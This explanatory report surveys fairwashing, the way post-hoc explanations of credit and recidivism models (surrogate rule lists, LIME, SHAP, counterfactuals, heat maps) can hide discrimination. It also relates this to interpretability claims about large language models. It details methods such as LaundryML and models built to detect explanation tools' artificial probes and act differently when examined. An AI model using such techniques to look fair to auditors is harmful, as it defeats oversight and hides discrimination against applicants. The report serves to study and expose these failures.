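# Fairwashing, misleading explanations of AI models, and what they imply for developers' interpretability claims

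## What are post-hoc explanations, mechanistic interpretability and fairwashing?

Fairwashing means giving an unfair automated decision system an explanation that makes it look fair. The usual example is lending. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) imagine a bank whose model scores loan applicants on gender and income, with a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. The model codes men as 1 and women as −1, so a woman scores 1.8 points below a man with the same income. She would need 18 extra units of income to make up the difference, on a scale where income and gender take values of roughly the same size. When the bank refuses her a loan and she asks why, she is given an explanation based on her finances. Anders and colleagues call the example oversimplified, but they altered the model so that it made the same decisions as before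 while a standard explanation method attributed those decisions to finances.

Researchers have studied explanations of this kind under the name of fairwashing since 2019, mostly for models that score people for credit or predict reoffending. The companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models have now begun to publish findings about what happens inside those models. The public and regulators have to decide how much to trust these findings, and whether the earlier failures could recur in this newer work. The two literatures use different vocabularies, and some words mean different things in each.

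### Explaining a model after the fact

A black box is a model whose outputs people can see but whose inner workings they cannot inspect or understand. Some models are black boxes because their owners keep them secret, as a lender has commercial reasons to do with its scoring formula. Others are too large to explain. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) points out that a modern model's internal state can consist of millions of interconnected variables, which nobody could usefully convey to a layperson.

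Some engineers build models that people can understand from the start. Others rely instead on post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a model's decisions produced after the model is built, usually with a separate method. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, but a complex model needs a simpler approximation. That approximation can be wrong, and it depends on choices made by whoever produces it.

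**Surrogates.** A surrogate model is a simple, readable model trained to imitate a black box and shown as its explanation. Its maker runs a set of cases through the black box, records the answers, and trains something like a short list of if-then rules to reproduce them. The natural check is to count how often the two agree, and Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, use that count as their measure of fidelity:

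fidelity(c) = (number of cases x in X for which c(x) = b(x)) / |X|

b is the black box, c the surrogate, and X the set of cases. A surrogate that matches the black box on 900 of 1,000 applicants has a fidelity of 0.90. A surrogate can cover all of the black box's decisions, or only one decision and similar cases.

An attribution scores how much each input variable (an item of data such as age or income) contributed to one decision. The best-known methods are LIME and SHAP. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which starts from a single case and makes many altered copies of it by randomly switching off parts of the data. It runs each copy through the black box, then fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation. If a model predicts that a patient has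 flu, LIME might show "sneeze" and "headache" as reasons for the prediction and "no fatigue" as a reason against it. Ribeiro and colleagues claim only that the explanation holds for cases similar to the original.

SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing winnings among players who earned them together. Suppose a lender's model gives applicants an average score of 50 and gives one woman 20. Its expected score for her would be 45 given only her income and 30 given only her gender. Adding income first attributes 5 points of the loss to income and 25 to gender. Adding gender first attributes 20 to gender and 10 to income. SHAP averages over the possible orders, so gender gets −22.5 and income −7.5, which together account for the 30-point gap between her score and the average.

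Most models can't make a prediction when some of their inputs are missing. To estimate a model's output given only someone's income, SHAP in practice fills in the other inputs with stand-in values, often assuming that the input variables are independent of one another. LIME also relies on altered cases. Both tools may therefore test the model on people unlike any real applicant, such as someone with one person's income and another person's tax bill. A model could behave differently on these cases than on real ones.

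These methods can still be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a program that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. According to LIME, one of the program's decisions rested on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The program would have seemed reliable from its accuracy alone, but the explanation let people who were looking for faults see the problem.

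**Counterfactuals.** A counterfactual explanation tells a person what would have had to differ, with everything else unchanged, for a model to reach a different decision. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, an applicant is told that they were refused a loan because their income was £30,000, and that they would have been offered it at £45,000. Ideally, the explanation describes the smallest change that would have altered the decision. Wachter and colleagues proposed this form partly because it helps people act on or contest a decision without anyone having to examine the model's internal workings. It also suits lenders that must give a reason for refusing a loan, as US law requires, according to *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020).

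A counterfactual has one advantage over a surrogate, which is that anyone with access to the model can check whether it is true by changing the input and looking at the output. But most decisions have many true counterfactuals, so Wachter and colleagues recommended giving people several of them. The choice of which to show is important later in this report.

### Fairwashing

To call an explanation fairer than the model it explains, one needs a measure of unfairness. The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions:

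gap = | P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1) − P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0) |

where ŷ = 1 stands for a favourable decision and s marks the group. If a lender approves 60% of men and 40% of women, the gap is 0.20. The measure is blunt. It picks up bias in the training data as well as bias that arises in learning, and it doesn't identify the input variable responsible. Other measures exist, but Aïvodji and colleagues use this one for their main results, and it is easy to compute.

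A surrogate with high fidelity to a black box can still hide a gap in approval rates. Suppose the black box approves 300 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women, a gap of 20 percentage points. A surrogate agrees with it on everyone except 50 women, whom only the surrogate approves, and 50 men, whom only the black box approves. The surrogate therefore approves 250 men and 250 women, so its fidelity is 0.90 and its gap is zero. With two groups of equal size, every percentage point of disagreement can remove up to two points of the gap, so a customer told that the published rules match the model nine times in ten can't tell from this whether the remaining cases contain all the discrimination. It takes experiments to find out whether a short, readable set of rules can disagree with the model in just the cases that hide the gap, and Aïvodji and colleagues wrote a program that searches for such rules.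 *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) states the general condition that fairwashing is possible when the surrogates available at a given fidelity include both fair and unfair ones.

Aïvodji and colleagues coined the term in this setting and defined fairwashing as "promoting the false perception that a machine learning model respects some ethical values". This is broader than the name suggests, because "some ethical values" could include safety or honesty, and the definition is not limited to surrogates or to any one measure of fairness. They also restate it for a company, as claiming that its models are fair "while it might not be so". Under that wording, a company could fairwash a model without knowing whether it was fair.

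The word "fairwashing" comes from "whitewashing", covering a dirty wall with clean paint, by way of "greenwashing", which Jay Westerveld coined in 1986 for companies' false claims to care about the environment. A newer related term, "safetywashing", means presenting work as a contribution to safety when it contributes little or nothing.

Later papers have used the term both more narrowly and more broadly. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes fairwashing more narrowly, as the construction of a stand-in model that closely matches an unfair model's predictions but yields fair-looking explanations. *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (2026) applies the term to a procedure that involves no explanation. The procedure shifts the test data, for instance towards higher average capital gains, until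 the ratio between women's and men's rates of favourable decisions looks better. The 2019 wording covers both uses, so it is more useful for a comparison that has to extend beyond credit scoring.

### Looking inside the network

The post-hoc methods described so far mostly study a model's inputs and outputs. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the computations inside a neural network, the kind of model behind today's chatbots, from its internal activity. This activity consists of the long lists of numbers that the network turns text into and transforms layer by layer. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the field's standard is stricter than that of post-hoc explanation. Researchers propose variables inside the network, derive predictions from them, and then interfere with the network to test those predictions.

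The basic unit in mechanistic interpretability is the feature, a direction or unit in a network's internal activity that researchers take to stand for a concept. In work on credit models, "feature" usually means an item of input data instead. Single neurons make poor basic units because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by using overlapping patterns of activity.

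A sparse autoencoder is a tool for separating the concepts in a model's internal activity. It is a second network, trained to rewrite that activity as a small number of active features drawn from a very large stock. Training penalises it for rebuilding the original activity inaccurately and for using too much feature activity. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a mid-sized commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. The largest had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token (a word or piece of a word), and the rewritten activity accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the original. This measure is roughly comparable to fidelity for a surrogate, and it leaves up to 35% of the variation unexplained.

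People, or another language model, propose labels for the autoencoder's features by looking at the texts that activate each one most strongly. Anthropic listed features for San Francisco, the chemist Rosalind Franklin, lithium and function calls in computer code. Templeton and colleagues hold that, for a label to be supported, the concept should reliably be present when the feature is active, and changing the feature's activity should change the model's behaviour in a matching way.

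The second of these is steering, which means changing a model's internal activity to see how its output changes. When Anthropic turned up the feature that responds to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, the model's answers began to dwell on the bridge. The feature's label had come from reading texts, and this experiment could have shown that the label was wrong.

A circuit is a set of connected internal parts, typically features, proposed as the mechanism behind a particular behaviour. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) defines circuits as groups of features that interact to produce a behaviour. To test a proposed circuit, researchers switch parts off, or replace the activity in one part with activity recorded on a different input, and check whether the behaviour changes as it should if the proposed circuit is correct.

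### What "reputation management" can cover

Critics who say a company uses explanations to manage its reputation may be accusing it of different things. In the broad sense, they mean that it uses a finding to win more trust from outsiders than the finding supports, whether or not it intends to mislead them.

Aïvodji and colleagues had deliberate deception in mind. In their scenario, a dishonest company that fears an audit generates many candidate surrogates and shows the auditor one that makes the company look fair. To prove that a real company did this, an investigator would need evidence of what people there knew, such as internal messages or the discarded candidates, which experiments can't supply. Aïvodji and colleagues and Anders and colleagues played the dishonest party themselves, so their work shows that the deception is feasible but not how often anyone attempts it.

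A selective explanation can mislead without containing anything false. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives a fictional example in which a lender, Bob, refuses Alice a loan and tells her that she would have got it with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. This is true, and Alice gets the loan when she reapplies two years later after a raise. But Bob never mentions that the model would also have accepted her original application if she had been recorded as male, even though he claims to prefer explanations that change as few things as possible. Software can make such omissions routine. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) notes that some programs for generating counterfactual explanations let the operator choose which input variables an explanation may mention. If the operator leaves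 out demographic variables, the explanations will never reveal discrimination.

Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked when it doesn't rank first under the provider's own criterion for a good one. Evidence of cherry-picking therefore consists of the alternatives the provider saw and the criterion it used to choose among them, and the criterion is easy to change afterwards. In one of their examples, an applicant could succeed by earning €3,000 more and being male, or by earning €1,000 more, having a permanent job and being a year older. Counting the changes favours the first explanation, which reveals the role of gender. Measuring the distance between the applicant and the altered profile, an equally respectable criterion, favours the second (1.025 against 1.044). A provider who picks the criterion after seeing both results can defend either choice.

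In sincere overclaiming, by contrast, the people who make the claim believe it. Mechanistic interpretability is prone to this because researchers usually have no known correct answers to check their findings against. *Sparse Transformer* warns that without them, nobody can verify whether the features an autoencoder finds are real or by-products of how it reconstructs the model's activity. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents do this sort of research, found that several agents located features that separated one set of texts from another almost perfectly, but very few of those features steered the model reliably. A team that tested its features only on texts would report, in good faith, a discovery that a steering test might have undermined. Readers can also take a finding to show more than it does. Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception and cautioned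 against reading much into them, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different.

Evidence of overclaiming is in one way the easiest to get, because it consists of a published claim and the test that supports it, and requires no proof of motive. Running a stronger test than the published one is harder because it takes access to the model. Templeton and colleagues worked on a proprietary system, and for safety and competitive reasons they did not report its size and left the units off some of their plots.

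## How can an unfair model get a fair-looking explanation without being changed?

The black box described earlier approves 60% of men and 40% of women, and the published rules hide this gap at a fidelity of 0.90. Among 50 men and 50 women, the rules only need to refuse five men whom the model approves and approve five women whom it refuses, so that they approve 25 people in each group. The lender hasn't changed its model, which still refuses 30 women and only 20 men.

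### What it costs to hide a gap

Hiding a gap always costs some fidelity, and simple arithmetic sets the minimum. To show no gap, the surrogate must approve men and women at the same rate. Each person on whom it disagrees with the black box moves the approval rate of that person's group by one person's worth. If the common rate is 50%, the surrogate has to disagree with the black box on at least 10% of the men and 10% of the women. If the common rate is 55%, it has to disagree on at least 5% of the men and 15% of the women. Whatever the common rate, the two percentages add up to at least the gap:

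(disagreement among men) + (disagreement among women) ≥ gap

Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved this inequality in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, where they studied how much accuracy a model must lose if it has to treat two groups alike when the groups' true outcomes differ. Their proof also holds if the black box's decisions replace the true outcomes.

Overall fidelity counts each group's disagreement in proportion to the group's size. The cheapest way to close the gap is therefore to copy the black box exactly for the larger group and change answers only in the smaller one. This gives the best fidelity that a surrogate with no gap can reach:

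best fidelity = 1 − gap × (smaller group's share of all cases)

In the opening example, the maximum fidelity for rules with no gap is 1 − 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.90, which the lender's rules already reached. As the smaller group's share of applicants falls, a surrogate loses less fidelity by hiding the gap. Suppose the lender approves 540 of 900 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants. The gap is still 0.20, but a surrogate can hide it by approving 20 more women, and it then agrees with the model on 980 of the 1,000 applicants.

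In this example, the surrogate has an overall fidelity of 0.98 but misreports the decisions of one woman in five. Zhao and Gordon make the corresponding point about accuracy, which can be high overall while a minority group suffers a large error. A lender that reported fidelity separately for men (1.00) and women (0.80) would expose the deception. The usual single figure hides it, especially when the disadvantaged group is small.

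If the lender only shrinks the gap instead of closing it, the formula still applies, with the size of the reduction in place of the gap. With two groups of equal size, cutting the gap from 0.20 to 0.10 lowers fidelity by at least 0.05.

### LaundryML

The formula assumes that a surrogate can misreport the model's decisions for exactly the right people. Rules that openly favoured women would also look odd in an explanation. In 2019, Aïvodji and colleagues used their search program, LaundryML, to test how close readable rules could come to the formula's result.

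The program starts with a group of people who have complained about the model's decisions and want them explained. As with any surrogate, the rules have to reproduce the model's decisions on these people, right or wrong. The program needs only those decisions, so it works on any type of model.

It then searches for rule lists. A rule list is a series of if-then statements read from the top, in which the first rule that fits a person settles the answer. One might read "if the applicant has capital gains, approve; otherwise, if the applicant is under 25, refuse; otherwise, approve". An existing algorithm called CORELS can find the list that makes the fewest errors, with a penalty for length. Aïvodji and colleagues added a penalty for unfairness, so that LaundryML looks for the list with the lowest score on this formula:

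score = (1 − β) · error + β · unfairness + λ · length

Error is the share of complainants on whom the list and the black box disagree. Unfairness is the list's own demographic parity gap, and length is its number of rules. The operator sets λ, the penalty for each extra rule, and β, which ranges from 0 to 1 and sets the weight of fairness relative to fidelity.

Suppose two rule lists have three rules each, with λ at 0.005. One has an error of 0.05 and a gap of 0.20, and the other has an error of 0.10 and no gap. With β at 0.1, the more faithful list wins with the lower score, 0.080 against 0.105. With β at 0.5 and the same black box, the gap-free list wins, 0.065 against 0.140.

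After finding the best list, LaundryML takes one condition out of the pool that list drew on and searches again, then does the same for each of the other conditions. The new lists join a queue ordered by score, and the program repeats the process on whichever list is at the front. Aïvodji and colleagues used it to produce 50 lists for each of 12 combinations of β and λ, or 600 candidates per dataset. The company can then pick the one it likes best. In the experiment, the researchers kept the lists with less than half the black box's gap and took the most faithful of those.

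They tried this on two public datasets that researchers often use because of their known biases. Adult Income holds records of 32,561 people from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Among the complainants, the black box, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), had a gap of 0.13 between men and women. The chosen rule list had a gap of 0.058 and a fidelity of 0.908. The other dataset, compiled by the news organisation ProPublica, covers 6,167 offenders in Florida in 2013 and 2014, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. Here the racial gap was 0.17 for the black box and 0.080 for the rule list, which had a fidelity of 0.748.

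The Adult Income result is much stronger than the other, whose fidelity of 0.748 means that the explanation is wrong about the model's decision for about one person in four, compared with about half for a coin toss. Even with groups of equal size, a perfectly flexible surrogate could have reduced unfairness by as much as either list did with a fidelity of about 0.96. Both lists probably had lower fidelity because their rules were short.

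Aïvodji and colleagues also used FairML, which ranks input variables by how much a model depends on them, to compare the black boxes with the chosen rule lists. Gender was the second most important variable in the Adult Income black box and the least important in its rule list. On the recidivism data, race ranked 5th in the black box and 13th in the rule list. An auditor who applied FairML only to the published rules would see little use of gender or race.

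In the experiment described so far, a group of complainants must all receive the same explanation. The company's task is easier when only one person complains, because the rules then have to reproduce only that person's decision. For each person, LaundryML took the 10% of the complainants' group most similar to them and searched for rules that were fair within this neighbourhood and still gave the person the same unfavourable decision as the model.

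Aïvodji and colleagues did this for 2,634 women in the Adult Income data and 285 Black people in the recidivism data, all of whom had received an unfavourable prediction. The black box treated the groups unequally in every one of their neighbourhoods. With β at 0.9, the program found an explanation that showed no gap for every woman. On the recidivism data, it at least halved the gap for everyone. The company answers each complaint separately, so the rules it sends to one woman don't need to agree with the rules it sends to the next. Two women who compared letters might notice, but neither letter would look suspicious alone.

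The 2021 follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, repeated the group experiment more broadly. This time the program dropped the blended score and searched for the most faithful surrogate whose unfairness stayed under a fixed limit, repeating the search for 300 limits. The experiment covered four datasets, four definitions of unfairness, several types of black box and three kinds of surrogate. The table shows results for logistic regression surrogates, which use a simple weighted sum of the input variables, with unfairness limited to at most half of the black box's.

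| Data | Groups compared | Demographic parity gap of the black boxes | Fidelity at half the unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | women and men | 0.16–0.17 | above 92% |
| Marketing calls by a Portuguese bank | customers aged 30–60 and all others | 0.09–0.10 | above 96% |
| COMPAS (Florida offenders) | African-American and Caucasian | 0.24–0.28 | above 81% |
| Credit card default in Taiwan | women and men | 0.02–0.03 | above 90% |

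The credit card results are not very informative because the black boxes had almost no demographic parity gap to hide. Fidelity was lowest on COMPAS, which had the largest gaps. This is expected, since a surrogate has to disagree with the black box more often to hide a larger gap. The surrogates kept similar fidelity on people outside the complainants' group, and often on other black boxes too.

Logistic regressions trained with no fairness limit were only slightly more faithful to the black box than the fairwashed ones, so most of the disagreement came from the surrogate's simplicity. Someone who sees a fidelity of 81% therefore can't tell whether the company was hiding a gap or had only simplified a complicated model.

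The same paper measured how much surrogates of similar fidelity can differ in fairness by searching for the least and most unfair logistic regressions at fidelities between 70% and 98%. The range of unfairness was wider on Adult Income than on COMPAS, which fits the finding that Adult Income was easier to fairwash.

### Choosing among genuine explanations

A forged surrogate misreports some of the model's decisions, so in principle someone could detect the forgery. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that a company rarely needs to take this risk. Their argument concerns explanations of single decisions, such as those from LIME, SHAP and counterfactual methods, for models that use tables of personal data.

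In a cooperative context, the giver and the receiver of an explanation want the same thing. A company that builds a system for detecting skin cancer wants doctors to understand it, and an engineer debugging a model has no reason to fool herself. In an adversarial context, the two sides' interests conflict. A bank that has refused someone a loan knows the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision, so it has a reason to choose one that won't help the applicant do so. Bordt and colleagues also class job applications, university admissions and bail decisions as adversarial. The conflict need not involve discrimination. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* describes a hypothetical carmaker that explains a self-driving car's crash by pointing to human error or outside circumstances, drawing attention away from its own design.

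Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model usually has no "true internal reason" for its output, because there is no mathematically unique way to divide responsibility for that output among the input variables. If they are right, the company's incentive to mislead matters more, since there is usually no single correct explanation to hold it to.

Suppose a lender approves anyone who either earns at least £45,000 or owns a home, and refuses a woman who does neither. She would have got the loan with a higher income or with a house, and neither is more the real reason than the other. The lender can avoid choosing between these explanations by showing her the whole rule, but it can't do that with a large black-box model, so somebody has to decide which reasons to give.

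Even when everyone is honest, an explanation is also limited to what is in the data. If a diagnostic model is given a patient's age and blood pressure but not whether she smokes, an explanation might attribute her illness to age when smoking caused it.

A provider can often choose among several defensible explanations of a decision. Bordt and colleagues identify four places where this choice comes in: the explanation method, its parameters, the exact shape of the model's decision boundary, and the reference data. Some explanations are still false, even though the decision has no single true reason. If changing an applicant's recorded gender would reverse the decision, then it is false that gender made no difference.

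Bordt and colleagues showed how much the choice of explanation method matters by applying four methods to the same unaltered model's decision about one person in the Adult Income data. The methods were LIME, two versions of SHAP, and an attribution derived from counterfactuals with a tool called DiCE. SHAP gave a large share of the credit to the person's age, while DiCE gave the most to capital gains. The four charts look as though they describe different decisions. The researchers picked this example from the first six people in their test data and published the charts for all six, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how often methods differ this much.

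Bordt and colleagues' point is that these methods measure different things and should not be expected to match. The person who receives an explanation sees only one chart and cannot know that another respectable method would have given a different one.

Counterfactual explanations give the provider at least as much choice. For a common type of black-box model trained on German credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each individual. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, by Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, applies ten counterfactual algorithms to one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset. Nine of them produced an explanation. In one, having a bank account would have been enough for approval, and in another, having more investments would have been. Only one of the nine changed the applicant's sex, and it also changed every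 other input variable, so none of them shows whether sex mattered.

The same explanation method gives different answers under different parameter settings. LIME's explanation depends on how many altered copies of a case it makes and how quickly it discounts copies that are less similar to the original. LIME also draws its copies at random, so two runs on the same person can disagree even with the same settings, and a provider can rerun it until it gets a result it likes. Goethals and colleagues note that an explanation chosen this way is still technically correct.

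Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have found principled ways to set some parameters, including LIME's discount, and that basic tests can rule out unreasonable methods, such as those whose output doesn't depend on the model. But they think too many plausible options remain.

A model's decision boundary separates the cases it approves from those it refuses. Two models can agree on nearly all real people but have different boundaries, and then their explanations differ too. On medical data about diabetes, a linear regression and a random forest gave the same prediction for 94% of patients. Bordt and colleagues found that SHAP could explain the two models quite differently, even for a patient who got the same prediction from both. On the German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that were true of one model were also true of another. A lender that can choose between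 two equally accurate models can therefore also choose between their explanations.

Choosing a model because its explanation looks fair happens before the model goes into use, so strictly speaking it lies outside the question of how to explain a finished model. It is close to altering a model to mislead an explanation tool, but it requires no tampering. *X Hacking* (2024) reports an experiment on how easily ordinary software can find models with a more convenient explanation. The software trained candidate models for an hour on each of several datasets, and the experimenters looked for one that was more accurate than the original but for which SHAP no longer ranked the same input variable first. They found none in that time for about a third of the datasets. The experiment concerned variable importance in general, not unfairness, and the failures show that a company can't count on finding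 a convenient model. When the search succeeds, however, the company has a strong excuse for its choice, because the model is also more accurate.

**The reference data.** SHAP explains a person's score by comparing it with the scores of other people, and somebody has to choose those people. The choice can make gender disappear from an explanation altogether. Recall the bank model of Anders and colleagues, which adds up 0.9 times gender and 0.1 times income, with men coded as 1 and women as −1. For a model that only adds up its inputs, SHAP's attribution to a variable is its weight times the difference between the person's value and the average in the reference data. Consider a woman whose income is one unit below average:

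| Reference data | Attribution to gender | Attribution to income |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of men and women | 0.9 × (−1 − 0) = −0.9 | −0.1 |
| Women only, with the same average income | 0.9 × (−1 − (−1)) = 0 | −0.1 |

Both rows are correct. The upper row explains why she scored lower than the average applicant, and the lower row why she scored lower than the average woman. A bank could defend the lower row as comparing like with like. But a customer who reads that gender contributed nothing will conclude that the model ignores it, although gender accounts for nine tenths of the weight. Bordt and colleagues show the same effect with an invented population of two groups. Switching the reference data from everyone to one group moved almost all of the attribution from one variable to the other.

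An auditor who asked to see the reference data would notice if it included only women. Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, tested a subtler method. They left the model intact and drew a biased sample of reference cases, tuned so that the bias would escape detection. In a simulated fairness audit on real datasets, this reduced SHAP's attribution to the sensitive variable by up to 90%. That was the attacker's best case, not the typical one, but it shows that an auditor can learn little from an attribution without knowing how the provider chose the reference cases.

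### Is one method right and the others wrong?

The argument of Bordt and colleagues would be much weaker if explanation methods usually agreed, or if experts knew which to believe when they didn't. Krishna, Han and colleagues studied both questions in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees cared whether the methods picked out the same top variables, in the same order, and pushing the decision in the same direction, but didn't mind if the numbers differed, because the methods use different scales. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

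Krishna and colleagues tested these complaints by measuring how much LIME, a version of SHAP, and four gradient-based methods disagreed. Gradient-based methods use how sharply a model's output responds to small changes in each input. For a neural network trained on the recidivism data, which has only seven input variables, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the variables in partly opposite orders for several of the people tested. Disagreement was stronger on German credit data, with 20 variables. It was severe for a program that sorted news articles by topic, where most pairs of methods agreed on both the word and its rank for fewer than 10% of the most important words. Complex models, which are the ones that need explaining, also tended to produce more disagreement than simple ones.

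The exception was images, where LIME and SHAP ranked the regions of a picture in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. A provider therefore has more scope to choose a favourable explanation in some applications than in others.

Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 people, about half from universities and half from industry, pairs of explanations for the same recidivism prediction and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people fell back on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. They had no interest in misleading anyone, but for the most part they lacked a principled way to choose, so an employer who preferred one explanation could easily have chosen for them.

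When explanations conflicted, participants chose SHAP in about two thirds of the cases where it was an option, and some justified their choices by saying that one method had better theory behind it. This reasoning has some merit, because SHAP's rule for dividing credit is provably the only one with certain attractive properties, and LIME has no comparable guarantee. If regulators required SHAP, developers could no longer choose the method.

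However, the guarantee applies only after someone has specified what the model would output with some of the inputs missing, and there are several reasonable ways to specify that. Two of the four conflicting charts for the person in the Adult Income data came from versions of SHAP. The theorem also doesn't determine which reference data to use, or which of two equally accurate models a lender should use.

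A better reply is to require a fixed explanation method, even if no single method is the correct one. Accountants also have several defensible ways to value a company's inventory, and the rules restrict their choice so that nobody can pick the most flattering one each year. Goethals and colleagues similarly want governments to agree on which explanation method to use in which situation, with a say for the people affected. Until then, they want companies to disclose their method and its settings. They expect this to reduce manipulation without ending it. It would stop a company from switching methods between customers and expose a strange choice of reference data, but it would do less about a company that tried several models before settling on one.

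Bordt and colleagues doubt that the effort is worthwhile where interests conflict. An outside examiner who can't run test cases on the model can't check whether the explanations have anything to do with it. An examiner who can run them doesn't need the explanations, because she can measure the approval rates of men and women directly, on data she chooses. With the source code and training data, she could also rule out crude manipulation, but she still couldn't say which of several defensible explanations was correct, or object to a model design that works well on the lender's own data.

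They recommended models that people can read directly when society is unwilling to give the company any discretion. They expected such models to be harder to misrepresent, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested them against a provider with something to hide.

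## How can a model be built so that explanation tools miss what it does?

In the cases described so far, the lender supplies the explanation, but a regulator might instead insist on running LIME or SHAP on the lender's model herself. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) considered a company that has to let customers and regulators submit cases to its model and see the answers. They are unlikely to approve the model if they detect bias. Slack and colleagues built models that decided by race or gender alone, yet LIME and SHAP usually ranked a harmless feature as the most important.

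### Artificial people

LIME and SHAP both rely on altered cases that may resemble no real person. LIME, for instance, adds random noise to every value in a table of personal data, so a defendant with two earlier offences might become one with 2.3. When Slack and colleagues plotted real defendants and LIME's altered copies on one chart, the two groups were distributed very differently. Ordinary classification software can learn to tell them apart, so a company can combine two rules in one model:

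e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real case, and ψ(x) otherwise

Here e is the finished model, f is the biased rule, and ψ is a harmless rule that uses variables unrelated to race or gender. The model applies f to real customers and ψ to most of the tool's artificial cases, so the explanation describes ψ. That explanation can be perfectly accurate about the answers the tool received.

Slack and colleagues made f, the biased rule, as biased as possible. On COMPAS, the Florida data on reoffending, it predicted high risk for every African-American defendant and low risk for everyone else. On Communities and Crime, which covers 1,994 places in the United States, it predicted violent crime from the white share of the population. On German Credit, which has 1,000 loan applicants, it used gender. The harmless rule used a decoy variable, which was an added column of random values in the first two datasets.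 In German Credit it was an existing variable, the loan payment as a share of income. They built the models on 90% of each dataset and ran the explanation tools on the rest.

| Data | LIME puts the decoy first | SHAP puts the decoy first | SHAP, two decoys: race loses first place | Agreement with f on real cases (model built against LIME / SHAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% | 100% / 91% |
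| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% | 100% / 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | not tested | 100% / 80% |

For one COMPAS defendant, LIME's explanation of the openly biased rule gave race a weight of −0.42 and the decoy a weight of 0. After the researchers disguised the rule, LIME gave race a weight of 0 and the decoy a weight of 0.42.

SHAP was harder to fool, especially when the harmless rule combined two decoys. Its attributions must add up to a fixed total, so it tends to spread them over several variables when no single one stands out. SHAP still ranked race first for about a third of the defendants, which would give a regulator good reason to investigate.

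The last column shows how often the disguised model gave the same answer as f on real cases. Slack and colleagues also call this fidelity, though it compares two versions of a model and involves no surrogate. The 75% for Communities and Crime makes the perfect score against SHAP less impressive. The decoy there was random, so the harmless rule should agree with the biased one about half the time by chance. Disagreement in 25% of cases therefore suggests that the harmless rule was deciding about half of the real cases, which made the model actually less biased. This loss of agreement may be avoidable. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) reports 97% agreement for the same attack on this dataset with one decoy and 99% with two.

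The disguise depends on how well the model's detector can tell real cases from artificial ones. Slack and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. Race still appeared in LIME's explanations until the score reached about 0.8, and then the deception worked almost completely. SHAP's explanations began to go wrong at about 0.45 but worsened gradually, and only a very accurate detector hid race altogether. Changing the tools' settings did not help the regulator much, but switching tools sometimes did, because models built to defeat LIME did not work against SHAP.

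Slack and colleagues show that such a model can be built, but they do not report any company using one. Their biased rules were also cruder than anything a lender would be likely to deploy. The disguise hides only the reasons for the model's decisions, so anyone who had its decisions on real defendants could see that it rated every African-American defendant high risk.

### Altered heat maps

For models that classify images, an explanation is often a heat map that colours each pixel by how much it counted towards the answer. People tend to read the map as a picture of what the model looked at. Two studies in 2019 changed the map while leaving the model's answers almost the same.

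Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, adjusted an image's pixels, by amounts that are hard to see, until the heat map explaining the network's output matched a target they chose, while the output itself stayed about the same. In one example, a photograph of a dog got the heat map of a cat. In another, the map spelled out a sentence saying it had been manipulated. They tested six explanation methods on 100 images each, and the classification never changed. The attack also worked on three other network designs and a second set of images.

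This happens because many of these methods measure how the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel, and that response can change abruptly between two nearly identical images. Suppose a lender's score is the smaller of an applicant's income and savings. An applicant with an income of 50.0 and savings of 50.1 scores 50.0. A tiny change in her savings would not affect the score, so the explanation gives all the weight to income. If her income rises to 50.2, her score rises only to 50.1, but the explanation now gives all the weight to savings.

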